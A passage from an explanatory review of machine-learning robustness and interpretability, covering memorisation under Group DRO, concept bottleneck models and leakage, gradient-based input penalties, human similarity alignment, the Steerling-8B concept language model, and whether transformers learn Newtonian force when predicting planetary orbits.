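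Robust training can also fail to reduce a network's memorisation of individual examples. A network is usually said to have memorised an example if it labels it correctly only because that example was in the training data. In *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025) tested networks with privacy attacks, which try to extract information about the training data. Groups affected by spurious correlations were significantly more vulnerable than other groups. Group DRO and last-layer retraining made accuracy more equal between groups but did not remove this difference in vulnerability. On Waterbirds, neither method reduced memorisation of the affected groups. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robust methods can reduce a network's reliance on spurious features for prediction without preventing it from memorising them.

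This is unsurprising for last-layer retraining, which leaves most of the network unchanged. Group DRO trains the whole network, but it gives great weight to very few images, and the network can reduce its loss on 56 waterbirds either by memorising them or by learning what waterbirds look like.

*How Spurious Features Are Memorized* (2023) describes a more direct test for memorised backgrounds. The test combines the background of a training image with an unrelated object and checks whether the network still gives the original image's label. In the paper's theoretical setting, backgrounds are independent of labels, so a network that gives the original label more often than chance must have memorised which background went with which label.

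Sagawa and colleagues' results, however, show that a network can reach high worst-group accuracy without fitting all the minority training images. Their early-stopped Group DRO network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.2% on the Waterbirds training images and 86.0% on the test images. Ordinary training to convergence gave 100% and 60.0%, as expected from memorisation. With a strong penalty on large weights instead of early stopping, Group DRO scored 97.5% in training and 84.6% at test, so the amount of memorisation may depend more on how training is limited than on Group DRO itself. These accuracies are only indirect evidence of memorisation, since it may be possible to recover information about a training example even from a network that misclassifies it. Idrissi and colleagues also found a gap between training and test accuracy on the worst group for every method they tried, regardless of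 the strength of regularization.

Balancing known groups does not address spurious patterns that nobody has noticed, and these can be very rare. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) found that spurious examples making up only 0.001% to 0.01% of the training data could significantly reduce robustness. It also tested membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a particular example was in the training data, and found signs of a privacy leak.

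## Training a network on named concepts and human judgements

Balancing and reweighting change how much each example counts, but they don't specify which features the network should use. People can specify this more directly by naming concepts the network has to predict as an intermediate step, marking the parts of an input it should ignore, or judging which inputs are alike.

### Predicting the answer from named concepts

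A concept bottleneck model, a design that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, has a layer in which every number stands for a named concept. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes the model as two functions in sequence:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The concept encoder, g, turns the input x into a list of concept scores, and the classifier head, f, predicts the answer from those scores alone. Training requires the correct value of every concept for each example, as well as the label. Developers who train both functions together minimise a joint loss:

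L = loss(ŷ, y) + λ · (sum over concepts j of loss(ĉ_j, c_j))

Here c_j is the correct value of concept j, and λ sets how much errors on the concepts count.

Suppose, with made-up values, that the concepts are webbed feet, a flat bill and a hooked beak. The head computes 3·webbed + 2·flat − 2·hooked − 2 and answers "waterbird" if the result is above zero. A mallard is standing in long grass:

| | Webbed feet | Flat bill | Hooked beak | Result | Answer |
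|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder's scores | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.5 | landbird |
| After a correction | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.2 | waterbird |

A person who knows that mallards have webbed feet can set the first score to 1, and the answer changes without any retraining.

The correction fixes only this image. Concept labels move part of the problem from predicting the answer to predicting the concepts, because the bottleneck does not stop the encoder from using spurious features to recognise them. If most webbed feet in the training pictures are near water, the encoder can learn to predict webbed feet from the water. That could be why it missed the mallard's feet.

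#### Information hidden in the scores

The main objection to concept bottleneck models is that the concept scores can carry information about the label that the concepts themselves do not, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, which are equally common, and the only concept is "has wings", which is true of every bird. A head that received the true value could only guess. But the encoder can output 0.98 for birds over water and 0.92 for birds over land. Both scores count as "yes", so every concept prediction is correct. The head can then compute 100·ĉ − 95, where ĉ is the score, and predict "waterbird" when the result is positive. The result is 3 over water and −3 over land. If 95% of the birds are on their usual background, the model classifies 95% of them correctly by using the background, even though "has wings" is the only concept it reports.

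Training on the joint loss favours this arrangement. A model that always outputs 1 for wings and guesses the answer has a cross-entropy loss of 0.69 on the answer and 0 on the concept, whereas this arrangement has losses of 0.20 and 0.05. Increasing λ does not reliably prevent leakage, because scores of 0.999 and 0.998 could carry the same information if the head multiplied their difference by a larger number. Leakage also makes corrections to the concept scores unreliable. Setting the wings score to its true value of 1 gives a result of 5, so the model would answer "waterbird" for every bird.

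*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage with mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Leakage occurs when

I(Ĉ_j; Y) > I(C_j; Y),

meaning that the predicted concept reveals more about the label Y than the true concept does. In the example, the true concept reveals nothing and the predicted one reveals 0.71 bits. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) averages this excess over concepts, and also measures how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do. It reports both for four designs, from a single training run of each:

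| Design | Leakage about the label | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck model | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck model | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The last design has almost no leakage because it predicts the label from the image rather than from the concepts. A low leakage score is therefore poor evidence that a model uses its concepts. The scores also depend on how researchers estimate the information. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of classifier used for this estimate affected the stability of their measure, which they tested mainly on synthetic data.

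#### What it costs to stop leakage

The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the head uses it. In the wings example, this removes the leak completely but lowers accuracy from 95% to 50%. If webbed feet were on the list of concepts, accuracy would fall much less. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues more generally that the choice of concepts limits how far any design can avoid the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. It describes rounding as an ad hoc version of the information bottleneck principle, under which a good representation of a concept keeps all the information about that concept and nothing else.

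Concept embedding models instead relax the bottleneck to recover accuracy, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* warns that their richer representations tend to leak more information. Other designs give the head a bypass, a second set of features taken straight from the input. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that making such a model rely on its concepts alone can substantially reduce its accuracy.

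A third remedy changes the training but not the design. Koh and colleagues trained the head on the correct concept values instead of the encoder's scores, so it could not learn to use extra information in those scores. However, a head trained this way is not trained to handle the encoder's mistakes. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, tried a compromise on language models with about a billion parameters. The model received only correct concepts early in training, and the researchers then reduced the share of correct concepts to either half or zero. The two versions performed equally well on language tasks, but each concept's name matched the words it promoted better when half of the concepts stayed correct. The match was about 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.6 when none stayed correct.

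### Penalising the wrong reasons

Labelling every concept is a lot of work, and sometimes an expert knows only that part of the input is irrelevant. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) introduced a loss that uses this knowledge. The expert provides a mask, A, in which A_nd is 1 if input feature d (a pixel, for instance) should not matter for example n, and 0 otherwise. The loss is

L = answer loss + λ₁ · sum over n, d of [ A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd (sum over classes k of log ŷ_nk) ]² + λ₂ · (sum of squared weights)

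The derivative is the input gradient, which measures how fast the log-probabilities change when the feature changes slightly. The penalty pushes it towards zero in the marked regions. The paper rejects the alternative of making gradients large in relevant regions, because nobody knows in advance how large they should be, and they should often be small for examples far from the decision boundary.

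This loss is well suited to images of skin lesions with coloured patches. In a made-up example, a network's score for malignancy falls by 6, at a constant rate, as a patch goes from absent to fully visible. With two classes, the penalised gradient equals (1 − 2p) times the slope of the score, where p is the predicted probability of malignancy. For a benign lesion with p = 0.05, the gradient is 0.9 × (−6) = −5.4, and its square is 29.2. The answer loss for the same image is 0.05. *Right for the Right Reasons* recommends choosing λ₁ so that the two terms have similar orders of magnitude, so λ₁ would be about 0.002 here.

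Sun and colleagues used a closely related loss on robots, but it acts on the model's attention, not its gradients.

#### A zero penalty with the shortcut still in place

The gradient describes only very small changes, so the penalty can be zero while the network still uses the patch. Let q be the visibility of the patch, which is 0 or 1 in every training image, and suppose the score falls by 6·(3q² − 2q³). The slope has magnitude 36·q·(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0 and q = 1. The penalty is then zero on all the training images, but adding a patch still lowers the score by 6.

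*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) addresses this weakness by penalising the largest gradient that occurs anywhere near the training image:

L = answer loss + λ · sum over images of [ the maximum, over changes smaller than ε to the marked features, of the gradient's size on those features ]

With ε = 0.1, the slope in the example reaches 3.24, so the penalty is no longer zero. A network's curve could still be flat up to q = 0.1 and beyond q = 0.9, with the whole drop in between. Finding the maximum exactly is also intractable for complex models, and NP-complete even for fully connected ones, so the method uses approximations.

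A small penalty is therefore weaker evidence than an intervention. Pasting the patch onto images and checking whether the output changes would reveal the shortcut in both versions of the example. Adebayo and colleagues did this with their planted signals. Masks also work only when the irrelevant feature and the relevant one are in different parts of the image, so they can't be used for camera traces or a colour cast over the whole picture.

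### Matching human judgements of similarity

People can also influence a representation without naming concepts, by saying which images belong together. This suits cases where a network places two images close together because of their background or texture. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) found this problem in a standard vision transformer, which represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits.

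They argue that such networks capture fine distinctions, like those between dog breeds, but not broad ones. A dog and a fish are both animals, but they look different, and ordinary training does little to make a network represent their shared category.

#### From a small set of judgements to a large one

The human data came from THINGS, an existing dataset in which people saw three images and chose the odd one out. Collecting enough judgements to train a large network this way would be expensive, so the researchers trained a teacher model to imitate people and used it to produce more:

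1. Take a large vision model that is already trained, and fit an affine transformation (a linear map plus a shift) of its representations so that they reproduce both the human choices and how uncertain people were. On test triplets, the resulting teacher agreed with people 61.7% of the time. The ceiling is about 66.7%, because people don't always agree with one another.
2. Run the teacher on ImageNet and cluster its representations into meaningful categories.
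3. Use the clusters to draw new sets of three images, and have the teacher assign a probability to each possible choice.
4. Fine-tune other networks, the students, until the similarities between their own representations give nearly the same probabilities.

Suppose a triplet consists of a lizard, a dog and a fern. These are made-up probabilities for which pair belongs together:

| Pair | Teacher | Student before fine-tuning |
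|---|---|---|
| Lizard and dog | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Lizard and fern | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Dog and fern | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The training loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums teacher × log(teacher/student) over the pairs. It is 0.63 here and falls to zero when the two columns match. Reducing it moves the lizard's representation towards the dog's and away from the fern's.

#### Gains in agreement and robustness

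Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new judgements in a dataset called Levels to test the students at different levels of abstraction. The broad triplets contain objects from different categories, the fine ones contain objects from the same category, and the boundary ones contain two images from one category and one from another. The table shows the percentage of triplets for which the networks chose the same image as most people. Guessing would score 33%.

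| Type of triplet | Before | After | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 36.1 to 57.4 | 65.7 to 68.6 | 61.9 |
| Fine | 46.0 to 62.9 | 58.9 to 62.9 | 65.9 |
| Boundary | 70.4 to 93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

The gain is largest for broad distinctions, as the researchers had predicted. The networks can agree with the majority more often than individual people do because a single person's choices are noisier than the majority's. The students' uncertainty also became more closely correlated with people's response times, a rough measure of human uncertainty. On broad triplets, the correlation rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

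The networks were trained to agree with people, so results on other tasks are better evidence of whether the representations improved. With a linear classifier trained on one labelled image per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. Accuracy also rose consistently on BREEDS, a set of tests in which the training and test images show different subtypes of the same classes. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong, it rose by up to 9.5 points.

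These tests measure generalisation, not reliance on a known spurious feature. A test with groups, such as Waterbirds, would show more directly whether the student had stopped using the background. The teacher is also a large vision model, so a student may learn things from it that are unrelated to human judgements.

Non-experts' similarity judgements may also be the wrong guide in a specialised field. Most people would group two moles of similar size and colour, whereas a dermatologist might separate them because one has an irregular border. The method would presumably work with expert judgements, but someone would have to collect enough of them to train the teacher.

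### Named concepts inside a language model

Concept bottleneck models began with classification, where a few dozen concepts might be enough. A language model needs many more because it has to write about almost anything. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 33,732 named concepts and let it learn another 101,196 without names.

#### How a concept changes the next word

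The model computes a representation, h, for each token (a word or part of a word). A concept module after the last layer splits h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The known part, k̂, is a weighted sum of directions, one per named concept, and the weights are the model's estimates of how strongly each concept is present. The unknown part, û, does the same for the unnamed concepts, and the residual, ε, is whatever remains. The model's score for a possible token y is the dot product of h with that token's output weights, W_y, so the score splits in the same way:

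score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

As an example with made-up values, suppose y is "duck". The concept "waterfowl" has a weight of 0.9, and its direction adds 4 to the score at full strength, so it contributes 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. "Cooking" contributes 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, the unnamed concepts 1.2 and the residual 0.6, for a total of 6.0. The concept directions are parameters of this model, whereas TCAV has to estimate them after training.

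The concept labels apply to passages of text and not to single tokens. The model therefore combines its estimates k_t for the tokens t in a passage into the probability that at least one of them expresses the concept:

P = 1 − (product over tokens t of (1 − k_t))

Estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64, and the concept loss compares this with the label. Two more losses train the unknown part to reconstruct what the named concepts leave out and to be statistically independent of them. Training also drops the unknown part at random, which discourages the model from encoding everything in it.

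#### What the concepts cost

Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size range from 48.2% to 67.3%, with a mean of 57.8%. Madsen and colleagues stress that these models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. The gap is wider after instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests. Steerling-8B then averages 33.6% on six benchmarks, while five comparable models average 45.4%. These comparisons can't show how much of the gap is due to the concepts, because the models also differ in data and training method.

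A better-controlled experiment trained smaller models with and without the concept module on the same data. It included ordinary models, which generate text from left to right, and models like Steerling, which fill in masked tokens. In both families, the loss fell somewhat faster with added computation when the module was present, so there was no sign of a penalty that grows with scale. But the module made up about 89% of the smallest models' parameters and only 4% of Steerling's. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this puts the smallest models at a disadvantage and makes the improvement look steeper, so the faster rate may not continue.

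Removing the residual, which would make the bottleneck strict, reduced accuracy more. In a test on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy fell from about 36% to 31% on HellaSwag, a benchmark where the model picks the most likely continuation of a text. The researchers kept the residual.

#### Does the model use its concepts?

The split of the score into parts is exact, but this alone proves little. The residual is defined as whatever the other two parts leave over, so the sum would be exact even if the named concepts were meaningless. Madsen and colleagues therefore measured the concepts' share of the score:

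(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

The share contributed by concepts, named and unnamed together, was 87.6% for the model before instruction tuning and 89.3% afterwards. In the "duck" example the share is 5.4/6.0 = 90%, and it would still be 90% if the named concepts contributed 0.6 and the unnamed ones 4.8. A high share is therefore evidence that the model depends little on the residual, but not that it depends on concepts people can read.

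Steering provides a more direct test. The researchers added a concept's direction to the model's representations while it was writing, and another language model rated the text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept and for how well it read. For 72 randomly chosen concepts, the averages were:

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
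| First version, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| First version, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering clearly brings out the concept but makes the writing somewhat worse, and describing the concept in the prompt worked about as well overall. In the first version, roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. The further training included phases that rewarded the model for responding to injected concepts, so the improvement comes partly from training the model to respond to steering. Steering also shows only the effect of adding a concept, so ablation is needed to test whether the model's ordinary predictions depend on it.

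As a separate check on whether the directions match their names, a language model compared each concept's name with the tokens its direction promotes most. The first version averaged 3.73 out of 5. No loss in that version's training directly rewarded this match, so the result is fairly good evidence that many of the names are accurate. The further training included a loss that pushed injected concepts towards the tokens that express them, and the average afterwards was 3.77. But a direction can match its name and still leak other information. In Madsen and colleagues' example, a "sports" concept might also carry information about gender, so its contribution to the score would be correct but its name would be incomplete.

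### Who chooses the concepts

Experts can write the list of concepts for a small bottleneck model, but Steerling's list was made mostly using language models. One tagged 44 million passages of text, producing about 14 million different tags. The researchers clustered these, discarded about 17,000 of 80,000 clusters as incoherent, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. A smaller network then labelled the whole training collection. Its labels are noisy, and they averaged 2.94 out of 5 for relevance on passages held back from its training.

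Nine annotators saw the most characteristic words for each of a sample of 100 concepts and judged whether the words formed a recognisable idea. They said yes in 55% of responses, borderline in 27% and no in 17%. In a second, blind test with 34 concepts, annotators rated the machine-written names 3.98 out of 5 on average and names written by other people 3.50. The machine-written names are therefore about as good as human ones, but the study did not test whether the list contains the concepts a doctor or an engineer would need. The list's coverage follows the training text, with 38% of the concepts belonging to science and 8% to medicine.

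If an important concept is missing from the list, a strict bottleneck becomes less accurate or relies on listed concepts that happen to correlate with the missing one. A looser design lets the missing information in through leakage, a bypass or, in Steerling, the unnamed concepts and the residual, but spurious features can enter by the same routes. ICON also works from a list, so it has a similar limitation when a concept is missing.

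Suspected spurious features are also worth including in the list of named concepts. If "water background" is on the list, anyone can see how much it contributes to the answer "waterbird" and set that contribution to zero. Otherwise, the score for webbed feet may also encode the background. Naming the background helps only if someone checks its contribution, because the head can use every concept it receives. The list also cannot include concepts that nobody has thought of yet, which is one reason for interest in networks that learn physical concepts without labels, discussed next with planetary motion as the example.

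## Planetary motion as a test of whether networks learn the right concepts

Planetary motion is a good test of whether a network can learn domain concepts without labels, because physicists know what the concepts are. In Newton's mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine their future motion, and force connects these quantities to changes in velocity. Kepler had already predicted orbits without calculating forces, by treating each as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. A network that predicts orbits accurately could be using either of these approaches or a different one.

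In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million sequences from simulated solar systems. Each system has up to ten planets and a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses, and each sequence lists the bodies' positions at intervals of a week or six months. Coordinates run from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the sun), and the researchers divided each one into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token. The network predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

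### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues tested which concepts the network had learned by examining how it generalises from a few examples of a new task. They started with a candidate world model, which assigns a state to every input. For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities used in Newtonian mechanics. They then fine-tuned the network on a small dataset whose labels depend only on the state, and recorded its predictions for other inputs. If the network has an inductive bias towards the world model, these predictions should also depend only on the state.

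In their simplest case, a marker starts at position 1 on a line and moves right, moves left or stays. The input is a list of moves, and the state is the marker's final position. The researchers give every position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on 100 examples, and repeat this with 100 different datasets. Here are made-up predictions from four of them:

| Dataset | Right, right, left (position 2) | Right, stay, stay (position 2) | Right, right, stay (position 3) |
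|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probe has two scores:

R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

Here m_D is the network after fine-tuning on dataset D, and φ(x) is the state of input x. R-IB measures how often the network makes the same prediction for inputs with the same state. The two inputs that end at position 2 get the same prediction in three of four datasets, so R-IB is 0.75. The ideal is 1. D-IB measures how often the network makes different predictions for inputs with different states. Inputs with different positions get different predictions in three of eight comparisons, so D-IB is 0.375. The ideal is 0.5, because two random labels differ half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

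Orbital states vary continuously, so the researchers measure how similar two predictions are:

I(x, x′) = −(average over datasets D of [m_D(x) − m_D(x′)]²)

They compare this with the same quantity for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state. Suppose the oracle gives −0.1 for two observations in nearly the same state and −2 for two in very different states. A network with the right inductive bias would give about the same values, but one that ignored the state might give −1 for both. The orbit network matched the oracle poorly on 100 datasets whose labels were linear functions of the Newtonian state, often making different predictions for similar states and similar predictions for different ones.

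### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues also tested for force directly by fine-tuning the network to predict it along the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system. They gave the network the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the other points were poor. A nearest-neighbour method that received the true state predicted the forces well, so the examples contained enough information.

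In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. The training data included two true force values from every test orbit. The masses do not change during an orbit, so the network only had to learn how force varies with distance. They then applied symbolic regression, a method that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, to five samples of the predictions. It found a different formula each time, such as cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), where m₁ is one of the masses and r is the distance. Three of the five formulas do not include the distance. The same procedure found Newton's m₁m₂/r² every time when applied to the oracle's predictions.

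Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, which they call a galaxy. But each galaxy was 1,000 points drawn at random from the same test set, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions. The five formulas are therefore better evidence that no simple law describes the network's predictions than that the network switches between laws.

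The result does not depend on the star being much heavier than its planets. A transformer trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses also did poorly on the probe, and symbolic regression gave m₁/exp(r). The language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly predicted force badly from ten examples per orbit. However, that test covered only five solar systems, and much newer models are now available.

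#### Legal moves instead of the board

The probe gave mixed results for the line of positions and low scores for the board game Othello, where the input is a list of moves and the state is the board. In both domains, the networks' top prediction for the next move was legal over 99% of the time. But on a line of five positions, the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting the state and 0.68 for distinguishing states. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, did better on the line. On Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 for respecting the state and 0.62 for distinguishing states.

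On Othello, the transformer was less likely to distinguish two boards if they had the same legal moves (0.46) than if they had different ones (0.63). The networks were trained to predict the next move, which requires knowing the legal moves but not every tile. They seem to have grouped boards by their legal moves, much as an image network groups birds by background when the background is enough to fit the training data.

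However, the probe does not capture some of what the networks gain from training on moves. According to its scores, this training made the transformer no better at respecting the Othello board and worse at distinguishing boards. Yet when the transformer was given the new task of judging which player has more tiles, the training raised its accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6%. Across the five types of network, higher probe scores were still associated with better performance on such tasks, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.97.

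### From tokens to continuous coordinates

*From Kepler to Newton*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, changes the orbit network's input, training and architecture to find out what the network needs in order to learn Newton's concepts. The researchers simplified the task by using one time interval where Vafa and colleagues used two.

They began with the tokens. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbours in space, but a new network represents them by unrelated lists of numbers and has to learn from the data that they are close together. With 7,000 tokens, the network's learned map of space had an R² of only about 0.86. On simple one-dimensional waves, the error of the map approximately followed

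1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33),

where D is the number of training tokens and V the size of the vocabulary. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−1.15), or 0.45, and halving the vocabulary multiplies it by 2^(−1.33), or 0.40. If the vocabulary doubles, the network needs about 2.2 times as much data to keep the same error. But a small vocabulary makes the bins wide and the positions imprecise, so the best size increases with the amount of data.

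A poor map may not be the main reason for Vafa and colleagues' result. With their 7,000 bins and 20 billion training tokens, the formula gives an error of about one in ten million. This number is unreliable because it is extrapolated from a simpler task and far less data, but it suggests that enough data can make up for a large vocabulary.

The bins also obscure the effect of force, and more data cannot fix this. Each bin is 100/7,000 = 0.0143 AU wide. Over one week, the sun's gravity shifts the Earth's next position by about 0.0145 AU from where a straight line would put it, which is almost exactly one bin. For Neptune, which is 30 times as far from the sun, the shift is about 900 times smaller. A network could hardly calculate the force from a few consecutive rounded positions, so it would need to combine many.

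*From Kepler to Newton* therefore replaces the tokens with continuous coordinates and trains the network to minimise the squared distance to the true next position. This change lets small errors build up when the network generates a long orbit, because each prediction becomes an input for the next. Eventually the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off into space. To prevent this, the paper adds random noise to the past positions during training but keeps the correct next position as the target, so the network learns to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. A moderate amount of noise worked best.

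The researchers compared continuous coordinates with tokens by giving the networks 50 positions and having them generate the next 50. With the best noise level, continuous coordinates did better than tokens with the best vocabulary size for every amount of training data. Without noise, continuous coordinates could do worse than tokens when there was plenty of data.

### Two steps of history or a hundred

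These changes improved the predictions, but the network still did not represent force precisely. The last change was to limit how much of the orbit it could use. Newton's second law relates force to acceleration, so for short time steps the next position is approximately

r(t+1) ≈ 2·r(t) − r(t−1) + a(t)·Δt²

where r is the position, a the acceleration due to gravity and Δt the time step. As an example, take a circular orbit of radius 1 around a star at the origin, with an acceleration of 1 and a time step of 0.1. The planet moves from (0.995, −0.100) to (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.005, 0.100). Gravity pulls it back by 1 × 0.1² = 0.010, to (0.995, 0.100), which is on the circle. A network limited to the last two positions has to calculate something like this pull. One with a longer history can instead fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it.

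The researchers trained networks with different context lengths, meaning the number of past positions available for each prediction. They then used linear probes to look for force and for the parameters of the ellipse, such as its length and width:

| Context length | R² for force | R² for ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

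The short context produced a Newtonian representation, and the long context produced a Keplerian one. An R² of 0.9 is still high, so the networks encode both sets of concepts but differ in how precisely they encode each. Intermediate context lengths gave intermediate results.

The network with the longer context predicted orbits better, probably because fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out errors in them. The formula above uses only two positions and, ignoring the force term, multiplies independent errors in them by √5, or about 2.2. Anyone who chose the most accurate network would therefore choose the Keplerian one.

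#### Whether Kepler's ellipses are a shortcut

In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a post about the paper, Ziming Liu argues that the Keplerian network has a valid world model. People can predict the path of a thrown ball without calculating forces, and several theories can explain the same limited observations. The ellipse also determines the answer as long as one planet orbits one star, so it isn't a spurious feature for that task. It becomes inadequate when the task includes chaotic systems, to which Newton's laws still apply. Liu therefore suggests training on a wider range of tasks, so that the geometric approach no longer works for all of them. *From Kepler to Newton* only speculates that the Newtonian network would generalise better to unfamiliar situations. Its evidence for Newtonian concepts comes from linear probes, which don't show that the network uses those concepts.

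The choice of two positions also depends on already knowing Newton's law. Two are enough because the law is a second-order equation. A scientist studying a system with unknown laws could try many context lengths, but choosing by accuracy would favour long ones, and probes can only detect concepts someone has already named. The approach still requires much less prior knowledge than earlier work. Vafa and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues that recovered the law of gravitation from a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its architecture.

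Two positions are not enough to predict the next one if the star's mass varies and the network does not receive it as an input. In the example, a star twice as heavy would pull the planet to 0.985 instead of 0.995 from the same two earlier positions. The stars in Vafa and colleagues' data vary tenfold in mass, so two positions would leave the next one uncertain.

*Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?* (2026) found a similar effect in artificial series where each value depends on the previous two. A network trained on a single series needed only two past values, but one trained on many series needed far more, because it also had to infer which process produced the data. When it also received a separate stretch of the same series, a window of two was again nearly enough. For orbits, a network could use a long history to estimate the star's mass and a short one to calculate the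 force. Liu recommends a compatible design, which limits some parts of the attention mechanism to recent positions but keeps the overall context long.

### Force in the frozen network

Vafa and colleagues' negative result may depend partly on fine-tuning, which changes the network under test. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) replicated the orbit experiment and fitted a linear probe without changing the network's weights. On systems outside the training range, the probe recovered the inverse-square pattern of gravity with a correlation above 0.90. After fine-tuning, the correlation was about 0.05. Fine-tuning had changed the deep layers most. The network had discarded the planet's speed and distance, and relied instead on the masses, which stay constant. This would explain why three of Vafa and colleagues' formulas include a mass but not the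 distance.

Internò and colleagues conclude that the network had encoded the physics and that the test destroyed that encoding. This is compatible with the result of Vafa and colleagues, who ask what a network learns when it is fine-tuned on a new task. If force can be read from the original network but fine-tuning does not use it, the network still has a poor inductive bias for this kind of adaptation, but the failure is weak evidence about what the original network had learned.

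Fine-tuning was not always harmful in a second scientific domain, fluid simulations. For a turbulent layer of gas, a probe's estimates of internal energy had a correlation of 0.83 with the true values on the unchanged network and 0.81 after full fine-tuning. In a supernova simulation, the networks predicted the next state badly and probes on the unchanged networks mostly failed, but fine-tuning reduced the average error in energy to about 18%. Internò and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning can also teach a network a quantity it had not already learned.

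Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, tested whether networks use the physical quantities they encode. They trained networks to predict the next state of several physical systems and used a linear probe to find the direction for a conserved quantity, such as energy. They then replaced an input's value along that direction with the value from another input, and measured the correlation between the change in the output and the change in the quantity. For a pendulum, the probe had an R² of 1.00 but the correlation was −0.01. For orbits under gravity, the figures were 0.80 and −0.02, and a large pretrained fluid model gave similar results.

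When Liao and Cao trained a new output to report an energy-related quantity from the same pendulum network, the correlation rose to 0.97, but this is less surprising because they trained that output to depend on energy. The near-zero correlations are also not conclusive because, as Liao and Cao acknowledge, the network may encode the quantity along other directions too. The results also don't settle whether the two-position network uses force, because a network using Newton's method needs acceleration, but not energy, to calculate the next position. A direct test would be to change that network's representation along the force direction and check whether the planet's next position shifts by the amount that Newton's law predicts.

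### Adding physical structure without shortening the context

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the 7,000 bins and a long context but changed the training and architecture in other ways. In one change, they trained the network to predict a labelled concept, angular momentum, as a second output, which they did not use when generating orbits. Angular momentum depends on a planet's mass, distance and sideways speed, and stays constant along an orbit. Over five training runs, the average squared position error fell from 0.86 AU² without this output to 0.14 AU² with it. But when both versions received velocities and masses as inputs, the errors were 0.23 without it and 0.14 with it, and the version with angular momentum was better in only three of five runs. Part of the original gain therefore probably came from the extra information in the labels.

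They also added a component that calculates each planet's next movement from the distances and relative motion between bodies, so that when the whole system is rotated, the component's output rotates with it. In three runs with coordinates measured relative to the star, this reduced the error from 0.20 to 0.06 AU². Across rotated systems, it did better than a general-purpose component of about the same size in four of five runs, so the improvement is not due only to having more parameters.

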